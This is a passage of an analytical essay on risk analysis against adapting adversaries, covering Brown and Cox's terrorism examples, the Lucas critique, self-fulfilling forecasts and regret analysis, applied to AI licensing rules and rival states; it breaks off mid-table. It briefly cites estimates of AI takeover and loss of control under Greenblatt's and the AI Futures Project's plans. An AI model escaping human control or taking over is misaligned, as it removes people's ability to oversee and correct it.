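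Attackers can make an estimate wrong without reading it, by choosing when to act. Suppose the chance that an attack on a port would succeed changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. An analyst might enter the average, 50 per cent, as the port's vulnerability. But a group that waits for a day when its chance is at least 50 per cent will wait two days on average and succeed 75 per cent of the time. A group that holds out for 90 per cent will wait about ten days on average and succeed 95 per cent of the time. Vulnerability, the second factor in the formula, is the chance of success given that an attack happens, so it depends on the attackers' patience as well as on the port's guards.

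### Two plans and a test

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the government keeps its analysis secret. Terrorists have the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. With no defence, either plan would kill 1 million people if it succeeded. The government can defend heavily against one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each death toll to 200,000. The terrorists care only about success, so they choose the plan that is more likely to work.

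An analyst with these figures would predict plan B. Heavy defence against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while light defence against both plans saves an expected 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000). The government should therefore defend heavily against B.

But suppose the terrorists can test plan B in advance and find out for certain whether it will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, in which case they use it. If it won't, they turn to plan A, which still has a 30 per cent chance. Heavy defence against B saves 540,000 lives, as before, because it does nothing about plan A. Light defence against both now saves

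0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

so it becomes the better choice. The government's knowledge of the two plans is the same in both cases. Only the terrorists' ability to learn has changed.

The table gives the expected deaths in these two cases and in two others.

| What the terrorists do | No defence | Heavy defence against B | Light defence against both |
|---|---|---|---|
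| Choose B without a test | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Test B first | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Test both, and use A if both would work | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Test neither, but see the defences and try to kill as many as possible | 600,000 | 300,000 | 120,000 |

In the third row, which Brown and Cox also consider, the terrorists attack with plan A 30 per cent of the time and plan B 42 per cent of the time. In the remaining 28 per cent, they learn that neither plan would work and do not attack. Brown and Cox's claim that this case has the lowest risk for the government is true only of the chance of an attack. Every attack succeeds, so with no defence the expected toll is 720,000, higher than if the terrorists had tested nothing.

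The last row adds a reaction to the defence itself, which the original example leaves out. Brown and Cox's terrorists don't mind whether they kill 1 million people or 100,000. If they did, and could see that the government had defended heavily against B, they would switch to plan A without needing a test, and the toll from heavy defence would be 300,000 instead of 60,000.

Heavy defence against B is best in only one of the four rows, the one that matches the analyst's prediction. It can still be the right choice if that row is likely enough. If the only doubt is whether the terrorists can test plan B, heavy defence is better as long as the chance that they can is below 62.5 per cent.

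The formula also gives the right answer if the experts know about the test. They would enter a 60 per cent chance of an attack with plan B, which is certain to succeed, and a 40 per cent chance of one with plan A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The risk with no defence is then 720,000, as in the table. Brown and Cox object to probabilities that ignore what attackers may find out before they act, not to expert judgement itself. People who misuse AI can often easily find out whether an attack will work, for example by trying it on a copy of the victim's software.

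### What past attacks can hide

Brown and Cox use invented data to show how relying on records of past attacks instead of experts' opinions can also go wrong. Suppose a government has records of two kinds of attack, such as bombings and raids, but doesn't know that only some of the attackers were well trained.

| Attackers | Successful bombings | Successful raids |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
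| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The government sees only the bottom row, where bombings appear about four times as likely to succeed as raids, so it spends its money on stopping bombings. If this makes all the attackers switch to raids, the government expects 11 per cent of the raids to succeed, which would reduce successes from 615 to about 230 out of the same total of 2,111 attacks.

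But raids are easier than bombings for both groups. Bombings looked easier only because the elite attackers preferred them. If each group keeps its own success rate for raids, about 1,029 attacks will succeed, and the new defences will have made things much worse. Elite attackers might not succeed in 91 per cent of raids, since they had tried only 11 and may have picked the easiest ones. But switching to raids would help them as long as they succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time.

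The same thing could happen with records of AI misuse. If skilled criminals mostly use closed models and beginners mostly use open ones, closed models will be used in a larger share of successful attacks even if open models are just as useful to each group. A regulator who concluded from this that open models were safer might push skilled criminals towards them.

### Smugglers and shipping containers

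After this exchange, *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applied the rival methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It compared event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other techniques, and examined what each required analysts to assume and estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors scan 20 per cent of containers and are considering scanning 60 per cent. If scanners never miss anything, a smuggler's chance of getting through falls from 80 to 40 per cent. An event tree with a fixed chance of an attempt would show the risk halving. But a smuggler who hears about the scanners might give up, choose a port with fewer of them, or bring the material ashore in a small boat. To allow for this in the tree, an expert has to combine the smuggler's aims, knowledge and alternatives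 into one new probability for each level of scanning.

Merrick and Parnell found that estimating what an attacker is likely to do is a complex judgement, particularly because the attacker adapts to the defender's decisions. Methods designed for intelligent adversaries, such as adversarial risk analysis, split this judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk changes when the defence does. Parnell had chaired the committee that recommended such methods, so the conclusion is not surprising. The comparison used an illustrative problem, which can show what a method leaves out but not how well it predicts what real smugglers do.

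Brown and Cox doubt that experts can predict an adversary's decisions at all. They cite 2005 research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they summarise as showing that expert forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Some people did much better in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, which began in 2011, but they answered hundreds of questions and soon learned whether they had been right. Biological attacks are too rare to give experts that kind of practice.

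A second National Research Council committee reviewed the department's methods more widely in 2010. It found that only the methods for natural disasters were yet adequate to support decisions. This roughly fits Stern and Wiener's spectrum of hazards, since natural disasters do not react.

### The same formula for AI

The formula remained in use after the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists, an American think tank, applies threat × vulnerability × consequence to AI in *Converging Risks* (May 2026). The report divides threat into intent and capability, and its examples of vulnerability include badly secured models and agencies without enough technical staff. AI can raise all three factors, for instance by making attackers more capable, adding new weak points to computer systems and leaving less time to respond.

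The federation knows about the criticism. It cites an earlier paper by Cox and warns that threat, vulnerability and consequence are not always independent, because attackers adapt and weak points shift as defences change. It therefore treats the formula as a rule of thumb, not a literal equation.

The Federation of American Scientists does discuss reactions. It describes how China sped up work on its own chips after the United States restricted exports, and how open models can undermine controls on closed ones. It suggests that attackers may lose interest in a society that recovers quickly. It recommends war games, in which people play the different sides, to study how a crisis might escalate.

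But it uses the formula to organise its advice, not to calculate the effect of a policy. Its summary groups the recommendations by how they should lower threat, vulnerability and consequence. It lists chip restrictions among the measures that limit what dangerous actors can do, but where it recommends them, it does not weigh that benefit against China's efforts to replace the chips. A policymaker who wanted to make that comparison would have to estimate China's reaction separately.

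A reaction to a policy can change factors that the policy wasn't meant to affect. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that criminals use a company's AI model to attack a hospital, a 50 per cent chance that they succeed if they try, and damage of 100 units if they succeed. The risk is 10 units. The company adds a safeguard that halves the chance of success, which seems to reduce the risk to 5 units.

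If the criminals switch to an open model, their chance of success might be 40 per cent. With no developer able to warn the hospital, the damage might rise to 150 units. The risk would then be 0.2 × 0.4 × 150, or 12 units, more than before the safeguard. But if the extra trouble made three quarters of the would-be attackers give up, the chance of an attack would fall to 5 per cent and the risk to 3 units. The company meant to change only the model's vulnerability to misuse, but the criminals' reaction also changed the threat and the consequence.

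## Do reactions make fixed-probability estimates meaningless?

The supporters of the licensing rule put the rival's risk at 4 points and kept it fixed. One critic might say the true figure is 7. Another might accept 4 as the risk without the rule, but not with it. A more radical critic would say that no true figure exists, because a probability can't describe a choice the rival's leaders haven't made yet.

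If a fixed-probability estimate is inaccurate, better intelligence about the rival will improve it. If it is right for only one policy, the analyst needs another estimate for the other policy. But if no such probability exists, nobody can compare risks numerically whenever a rival can respond.

In its simple form, the radical objection rules out too much. Insurers set sensible burglary premiums even though next year's burglars haven't chosen their houses yet. A rival government is harder to forecast than thousands of burglars, because there is only one of it and it may never have faced the same decision before. An estimate of its behaviour is therefore less reliable, but still meaningful.

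### Averaging over the reactions

An analyst can treat the rival's reaction as one more uncertain event. The risk under a policy is then the average of the risks under each possible reaction, weighted by how likely that reaction is if the government adopts the policy:

p(catastrophe given policy) = sum of p(reaction given policy) × p(catastrophe given policy and reaction)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival carries on as before, a 30 per cent chance that it speeds up and a 20 per cent chance that it reciprocates. The totals for these cases were 8, 14 and 6 points, so the risk under the rule is

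0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.4 points

The supporters' fixed estimate of 8 was too low, but they still ranked the options correctly, because 9.4 is below the 12 points without the rule.

The error could still lead to a bad decision. The rule reduces risk by 4 points according to the fixed estimate, but by only 2.6 according to the average. If the rule also delays useful medicines, and the government considers that as bad as 3 points of risk, the rule is worth adopting under the fixed estimate but not under the average.

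The figure of 12, for risk without the rule, should also be averaged over what the rival might do. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival introduces its own safety tests anyway, cutting its risk from 4 points to 2, the average is 11.6.

People will disagree about the weights. An analyst who thinks the rival has a 70 per cent chance of speeding up, a 20 per cent chance of carrying on and a 10 per cent chance of reciprocating gets exactly 12 points, which leaves the rule with no advantage. Because the disagreement is about how the rival will react, evidence about the rival can narrow it.

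### What the rival knows and the analyst doesn't

The radical objection has a more technical version. A critic had said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know more than they do. The terrorists' probabilities may then be "mathematically unmeasurable" given the defender's information.

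Suppose the rival's engineers know whether their next model works, and the rival speeds up if it does and otherwise carries on as before. Foreign analysts don't know whether the model works, so they can't determine what the rival will do. In probability theory, the rival's choice is called unmeasurable with respect to the analysts' information.

They can still judge how likely the model is to work. If they put that at 30 per cent, the chance that the rival speeds up is also 30 per cent. Something can be unmeasurable in this sense and still have a well-defined average. The same was true of the terrorists in Brown and Cox's example when they could test plan B.

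Estimating a probability is harder when analysts don't know what the other side can find out. In the terrorism example, the chance of an attack with plan A is zero, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on which plans the terrorists can test. Brown and Cox conclude that the defender can't always determine a single correct probability. Many decision analysts would weight these possibilities too, by asking at what odds they would bet on each. Brown and Cox find this reasoning hard to fault for a person deciding alone, but they want a government that relies on experts to consider the whole range.

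So even Brown and Cox leave the government with probabilities, though with several instead of one. They object to experts producing a single figure without the necessary information, and to officials trusting it. That is a good reason to distrust the 9.4 above if the weights are guesses. But it doesn't favour the 8, because a fixed estimate also uses weights, giving one reaction 100 per cent and the others zero.

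### Why a good forecast can give bad policy advice

Analysts who want better weights will look at the rival's past behavior, but that evidence predates the policy. The economist Robert Lucas explained why this matters in his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which criticized the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments.

The economic models that Lucas criticized used past data to estimate how households and companies responded to things like prices and taxes. To compare two policies, an economist ran each one through the model. Lucas pointed out that people's responses are decisions that depend partly on what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, those expectations change, which changes the responses that the model treats as fixed.

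One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. Models that included it implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's account, producers expand when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own goods. Inflation of 5 per cent therefore raises output if producers expected 2. But if the government keeps inflation at 5 per cent, producers come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

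How companies respond to a policy can depend heavily on how long they expect it to last. Lucas compared two versions of a tax credit for companies that buy machinery, one they believe is permanent and one they expect to last about a year and then be absent for about five. By his rough calculation, the temporary credit stimulates investment about 4.5 times as much, because companies hurry to buy while it lasts. Similarly, a rival's response to a three-month pause in AI development may be a poor guide to its response to a permanent law.

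A model can forecast well and still fail in this way. Lucas accepted that the economic models successfully predicted the next few quarters. Brown and Cox quote a 2010 evaluation of a crisis-warning system backed by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The developers found they could nearly reach their target of 80 per cent accuracy with a naive model that relied on whether a country was already in conflict, along with facts such as its population and whether it had mountains. A model that only predicts that current conditions will continue misses every outbreak of fighting and every return to peace, the changes governments most want to prevent or bring about.

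Lucas called simulations "meaningless" if they compare policies while holding people's responses fixed. His remedy was to estimate the responses separately for each policy, as the averaging method does. He thought economists could do this for stable rules that the government announces and the public understands, but he was much less hopeful about one-off measures. He thought the effect of a tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure accurately because the credit was so new at the time; most AI policies are at least as new.

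### When people read the forecast

People react to forecasts as well as to policies. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. If enough readers believed the scenario and were frightened into slowing AI down, their reaction would make the forecast wrong.

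A forecaster can adjust a forecast to allow for people's reaction to it, but people then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe this infinite regress as the origin of the belief that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible.

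They had already shown that the regress can have an end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a public forecast can take people's reaction into account and still come true, provided that the outcome stays within limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose that people take more precautions against an AI disaster when an official agency announces a higher risk, so that

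actual risk = 0.5 − 0.5 × announced risk

If the agency announces that there is no risk, nobody takes precautions and the actual risk is 50 per cent. If it announces 50 per cent, the precautions cut the actual risk to 25 per cent. The only accurate announcement is one third, because the actual risk is then 0.5 − 0.5 × ⅓ = ⅓.

Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election forecasts in the same year. His argument can be drawn in a square, with the announced risk along the bottom and the actual risk up the side, both from 0 to 100 per cent. The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A line from the left edge to the right edge shows the actual risk that would follow each announcement. If the line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct.

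In this example the agency could find the answer by trial and error. It announces 50 per cent and the actual risk turns out to be 25, so it announces 25 and the risk becomes 37.5, then it announces 37.5 and the risk becomes 31.25. Each error is half the size of the one before. If people reacted more strongly, so that the actual risk was 1 minus the announced risk, the agency could go back and forth between 70 and 30 per cent forever, even though 50 would be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine-learning systems that influence the people they make predictions about. If such a system is repeatedly retrained on new data, it eventually settles down as long as its predictions affect the data weakly enough.

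A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast. If people react only half as strongly as the agency thinks, the actual risk is 0.5 − 0.25 × announced risk, and the correct announcement is 40 per cent instead of 33. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

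The agency might not want its forecast to be accurate. If it announced a risk of 100 per cent, the actual risk would fall to zero, so the forecast would be as wrong as possible, but everybody would be safe. However, people who caught the agency exaggerating would believe it less the next time, so the formula would change.

### Sudden reactions

Simon's proof assumes that people's reactions change smoothly with the published estimate, but real reactions can be abrupt. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions scholars who think the proof rarely applies because reactions are so seldom smooth. Suppose a law stops the training of large AI models whenever the official risk estimate reaches 40 per cent. If the actual risk is 60 per cent when training continues and 10 per cent when it stops, no official estimate can be correct.

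Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that even here a forecaster can be right on average by randomising the forecast and learning from many cases. The agency could announce 39.9 per cent on a random 60 per cent of occasions and 40 per cent on the rest. The announcements would average almost exactly 40 per cent, and the risk would average 40 per cent (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40).

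But the risk would always be either 60 or 10 per cent, so a forecast of 40 per cent would be useless to anyone deciding what to do. Perdomo stresses that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind yet explain none of the variation in what happens. The method also needs a lot of data, because halving the error takes about four times as many cases. Routine cyberattacks may provide enough cases, but nobody will have a long record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

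### More than one correct answer

Simon's line can also touch the diagonal in several places, which means that more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. Savers who withdraw their money because they expect others to do so are trackers. A forecast of a bank run comes true if savers believe it, and so does a forecast of calm.

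Two governments are trackers if each races only when it expects the other to race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4 per cent if both hold back and 30 per cent if both race. Either forecast would be correct if both governments believed it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are in the same position at moderate levels of danger. Even an analyst who knew everything about those firms' profits and technology could not calculate the probability of disaster without knowing which equilibrium they will play.

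The radical critic is right here that the model leaves the probability open. But analysts know things that aren't in the model, such as whether the two governments have kept earlier agreements and what they are building now. If this evidence suggests a 75 per cent chance that both hold back, the risk is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 30 = 10.5 per cent. The 10.5 per cent figure is much less reliable than the 4 or the 30, because a speech or a leaked plan could change what each government expects of the other overnight.

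It can be hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether expectations decided the outcome. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) cites several economists who think currency crises can be self-fulfilling, with investors selling a currency because they expect others to sell it. But Paul Krugman argued that the crises of the 1990s support this less strongly than some researchers had claimed.

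### What published AI estimates assume

Estimates of the risk from AI are easy to quote without the conditions their authors attached. In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo says he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies and countries keep racing as they are. If the United States and China carry out his group's "Plan A", he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

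AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban the rapid acceleration that would come from AI automating AI research, make companies publish how they train their models, and check each other's compliance. To stop either side gaining if the deal collapses, each would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. *AI 2040* suggests that the United States could build these data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

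The 15 per cent therefore assumes that China agrees, which is the most important reaction. It isn't the risk after an American proposal, since China might refuse or stall. The plan puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, but that estimate also accounts for the possibility that no president ever tries. A president deciding whether to propose it needs to know how likely China is to accept and how high the risk would be if it refused. If, say, the chance of acceptance were 40 per cent and the risk after a refusal were 60 per cent, the risk after a proposal would be 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 60 = 42 per cent, almost three times the figure for the deal itself.

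Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, partly because he assumes that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. If he is right, American regulation would slow China to some extent whatever its leaders decided.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives another set of estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He puts the chance of an AI takeover between 7 and 75 per cent, depending on how much effort governments and companies make. The 7 per cent is for Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years for that work, and in Plan C a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that gives it little support. The 75 per cent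 is for Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a serious effort.

No single government or company can choose Plan A, because it describes a world in which other countries have already responded well. The 68-point gap between Plan A and Plan E therefore doesn't measure the benefit of choosing one over the other. Plan B depends on rivals not catching up, stealing the technology or attacking for up to three years. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which need much less cooperation from other countries.

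Like the two scenarios in Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts, these figures combine one side's actions with everyone else's responses. They are useful for deciding how worried to be and which outcome to aim for. But the difference between two of them doesn't show what a single government's decision would achieve, and quoting them for that purpose treats conditional estimates as fixed ones.

### When one figure is good enough

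Sometimes a rival has few ways to react. A laboratory that already uses every chip it can get can't speed up much when a competitor slows down. An attacker's options may also be so unequal that nothing it learns would change its choice. In Brown and Cox's example, terrorists prefer a plan with a 60 per cent chance of success to one with a 30 per cent chance. If the terrorists' research could only move the first figure to 40 or 80 and the second to 25 or 35, they would choose the same plan whatever they found, and a fixed prediction would be correct.

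A fixed estimate can also work if rivals or misusers can't see the measure or have no time to respond. Criminals can't adapt to a monitoring system they don't know about, at least until the company starts closing their accounts. OpenAI's competitors could do little about its eleven-day pause before it ended. But Lucas warned against assuming that reactions are slow. A temporary income tax surcharge, for example, makes households immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income. Slow reactions also matter if the policy lasts long enough for them to occur. The economic models of Lucas's day roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of the early 1970s, but not the worsening tradeoff between inflation and unemployment that followed.

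A rival may also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the policy. If the rival in the licensing example were going to speed up anyway, its risk would be 10 points with or without the rule. The totals would be 14 with the rule and 18 without it, instead of 8 and 12. Both fixed estimates would be 6 points too low, but the difference between them would still be 4.

For a simple choice between two policies, the ranking matters more than the exact figures. The licensing rule cuts the domestic risk by 4 points, so it increases the total only if the rival's risk rises by more than 4. In the original example, the rival's risk could rise by 6, so the government has to consider how likely that is. If a chip shortage limited the rise to 3 points, the total under the rule would be at most 11, and the rule would be safer than doing nothing, whatever the rival did.

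## What can be calculated instead?

If analysts knew how likely the rival was to speed up under the licensing rule, they could average over its reactions and compare the result with the 12 points for having no rule. They usually don't know this, but they can try to work out the rival's choice from its aims, or look for a policy that makes sense even if that choice stays uncertain.

### Working backwards through a game tree

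A game tree looks like the event tree that DHS used for bioterrorism, but it has no probabilities on the adversary's decisions. Analysts write down what each final outcome is worth to each side, then work through the tree using what economists call backward induction. They start with the last decision and assume that whoever makes it will choose the outcome they like best. They repeat this for each earlier decision until they reach the original policy.

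Suppose the government adopts the licensing rule, and the rival can then speed up or carry on as before. If the rival speeds up, the government can tolerate it, for a total of 14 points of risk, or cut off the rival's imported chips, for a total of 11. The government prefers the lower risk, so it would cut off the chips. For the rival's leaders, carrying on is worth 5, speeding up with imported chips is worth 10, and speeding up without them is worth 2. They foresee the cutoff, so they carry on. The total risk is then 8 points, and the rule is better than no rule.

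If the government had no control over the chips, the rival's leaders would compare 10 with 5 and speed up. The total would be 14, and the government would do better without the rule. Whether a safety rule is worth having can therefore depend on a threat that nobody carries out.

This method's weakness is that it assumes both sides know a lot about each other. As Rios and Rios Insua point out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other side knows its own. They consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide information. In the example, the rival might have a secret stockpile that makes speeding up worth 6 even without imports. It would then speed up, the government would cut off the chips, and the total would be 11, whereas the tree gave 8 with no indication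 of uncertainty. The rule would still be slightly better than having no rule.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009 David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis, which allows each side to be unsure what the other wants. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) lists later applications to piracy, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. Analysts advise only one side and treat the other side's decision as uncertain. They usually derive the probability of each possible decision by working through the choice from the adversary's point of view many times, each time with a different guess about the adversary's aims and beliefs. They could instead ask experts for these probabilities, as DHS did.

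Rios and Rios Insua give an invented example in which DHS is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on every flight. Terrorists must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing DHS's decision. DHS first scores the possible outcomes by its own values. No successful hijacking scores 100 without marshals and 80 with them, because marshals are expensive. A successful hijacking scores 10 without marshals and 0 with them. DHS thinks an attempt would succeed 80 per cent of the time without marshals and 10 per cent with them.

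DHS then describes the terrorists. It gives an 80 per cent probability to Class I, who can think through DHS's decision, and 20 per cent to Class II, about whom it knows less. For each class it sets ranges for how much the terrorists value success and how likely they think it is. A computer picks values from these ranges, works out whether hijacking is the terrorists' best choice, and repeats this 10,000 times. Class I attempts a hijacking in 84 per cent of the runs and Class II in 39 per cent, so the overall chance of an attempt is

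0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 39% = 75%

With that probability, the expected score is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without. The choice doesn't depend on the 75 per cent being accurate, because on these scores marshals are better whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31 per cent. The chance would be above that even if all the terrorists were in Class II.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002) used a simpler rule, in which the probability of each attack is proportional to its expected value to the terrorists. If a truck bomb is worth 90 to them and a biological attack 60, the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent. Rios and Rios Insua object that terrorists with those values would choose the truck bomb every time. Paté-Cornell and Guikema agree that this would be true if the United States knew the terrorists' values for certain, but they treat the proportional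 rule as a rough allowance for its uncertainty. Adversarial risk analysis includes that uncertainty explicitly. Analysts who are fairly sure of the 90 and the 60 would give the biological attack a probability near zero, while analysts who are very unsure would give it nearly half.

For the licensing rule, analysts would imagine the decision of the rival's leaders. Suppose that while the licensed companies wait for approval, speeding up would raise the rival's chance of taking the lead by 18 percentage points and its risk of an accident by 6. The leaders will speed up if they think an accident would be less than three times as bad as taking the lead would be good. Analysts don't know this ratio. If they think it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival speeds up, and the risk under the rule is

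0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 8 = 11.6 points

This is just below the 12 points without the rule. If they think the ratio is between 0 and 4, the chance is 75 per cent, the risk is 12.5 points and the rule is worse than having no rule. With results this close, the government should ask its intelligence agency how much the rival's leaders fear an accident, which is more useful than asking for a better probability.

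The rival's leaders may be trying to predict the government's decision while the government tries to predict theirs. Rios and Rios Insua have analysts follow this chain of reasoning until their information runs out. The analysts then treat the remaining possibilities as equally likely and check whether a different assumption would change their advice. If it would, they need more intelligence about the rival.

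A policy can also reveal information. In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, a government has divided its guards equally between two sites, but believes that terrorists think Site 1 is better protected. The terrorists can see guards move but don't know how many each site had originally. The best decision is to move 15 per cent of all the guards from Site 1 to Site 2, where the terrorists will probably attack anyway. This raises the chance of stopping the attack from 50 to about 63 per cent. If the government moves many more, the terrorists will realise that Site 1 is now the weaker target. Similarly, a rival might infer from a sudden licensing rule that the government has seen something alarming in its own laboratories, and respond to that news as well as to the rule.

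Tests of the method against real opponents would be more convincing than invented examples. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) comes closer by simulating a convoy choosing a route during an insurgency. Planners did better when they used adversarial risk analysis, but the insurgents were simulated too, and the planners started with probabilities for each type of opponent they might face. This is good evidence that the method helps against the kinds of opponent analysts have thought of.

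To apply it to AI misuse, analysts need to know who the misusers might be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that security specialists have mostly classified attackers by their past actions. That is less useful to a developer about to publish an open-weight model, because the people who will misuse the model haven't acted yet.

### How likely would a bad reaction have to be?

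Break-even analysis calculates how likely a reaction would have to be to change the decision, without estimating how likely it is. Suppose the rival will either speed up, with probability p, or carry on as before. The risk under the rule is then 8 + 6p, which is lower than the risk of 12 without the rule as long as p is below two thirds. An official who thinks the chance of speeding up is 20 per cent and another who thinks it is 50 per cent can both support the rule without settling their disagreement.

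In general,

break-even probability = fall in domestic risk ÷ rise in the rival's risk if it speeds up

If speeding up would add 10 points instead of 6, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. A chance that the rival reciprocates raises the threshold. If that chance is 20 per cent, the rule is better as long as the chance of speeding up is below about 73 per cent.

Security researchers use this method when they can't estimate a threat. In 2011 John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the increase in American spending on homeland security since September 11 would be worth its cost only if it stopped more than 1,600 attacks a year like the 2010 attempt in Times Square. Few people could estimate the number of such attacks, but most would expect fewer than 1,600 a year.

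Break-even analysis is less helpful when the threshold falls in the middle of the range that experts consider plausible. It also assumes the sizes of the effects, which may be as uncertain as the probability. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) offers one way to put an upper limit on China's reaction to an American slowdown. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which may limit how much China could gain by hurrying. The paper is mainly about preserving America's advantage, not about the total risk, and it considers ways the argument could fail, such as China pooling its computing power or export controls breaking down.

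### Worst cases and regrets

Analysts who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. If they put the chance that the rival speeds up between 20 and 60 per cent, and assume it otherwise carries on, the risk under the rule is between 9.2 and 11.6 points. The rule is better than no rule throughout that range. This is the simplest kind of robust choice, which means looking for a policy that does acceptably well under every probability the analysts take seriously.

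If the range extends to 80 per cent, the risk under the rule could be as high as 12.8 points. A cautious government might then judge each policy by the highest risk in its range and choose to have no rule. If analysts exclude no values, the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent and the government is comparing worst cases. These are 14 points with the rule and 12 without it, so the comparison favours having no rule.

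Another approach is to minimise the maximum regret. A policy's regret is the difference between its result and the result of the best policy against the same rival.

| What this rival would do under the rule | Risk with rule | Risk with no rule | Regret of rule | Regret of no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Speed up | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Reciprocate | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
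| Highest figure | 14 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The rule is better by this standard, because the government would regret it by at most 2 points but could regret having no rule by 6.

The rule fails the worst-case test because the test uses only the rival that speeds up, leaving out the 4 or 6 points that the rule would save with other rivals. Regret includes those savings but not how likely each rival is. If the rival had a 90 per cent chance of speeding up and otherwise carried on, the average risk under the rule would be 13.4 points, worse than with no rule, yet the rule would still have the smaller maximum regret. Of these tests, only break-even analysis would take that probability into account.

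Adding an option can also change the regret of the existing options, even if the government rejects the new one. Suppose an official suggests threatening to sabotage the rival's laboratories. Against the rival that would speed up under the rule, the threat works and the total is 5. Against the other two, it starts a conflict and the total is 20. Because 5 is now the best possible result against the rival that speeds up, the maximum regret rises to 9 for the rule and 7 for no rule. The threat has a maximum regret of 14, so the government rejects it, but it also switches from the rule to no rule.

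Comparing worst cases makes most sense when an adversary wants to do as much damage as possible. A rival government usually doesn't want that, because an AI catastrophe would hurt it too. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), on mobile phone networks, recommends calculating risk both for the worst attack and for an equilibrium in which attackers pursue their own aims and take into account the effort an attack requires. The worst case gives the operator a guaranteed minimum level of performance, while the equilibrium is a more realistic forecast.

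*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies robust choice to AI agents in finance. It compares ways of containing the agents across a range of possible adversaries, allowing for what an attack would cost those adversaries.

### When doing nothing also provokes a reaction

So far the risk without the rule has stayed at 12 points. But without the rule, the rival may speed up because it fears an unregulated competitor. The risk from the rival would then rise from 4 points to 10, bringing the total to 18. The table shows four possible rivals and leaves out reciprocation to keep it short.

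| Rival | Risk with rule | Risk with no rule | Regret of rule | Regret of no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
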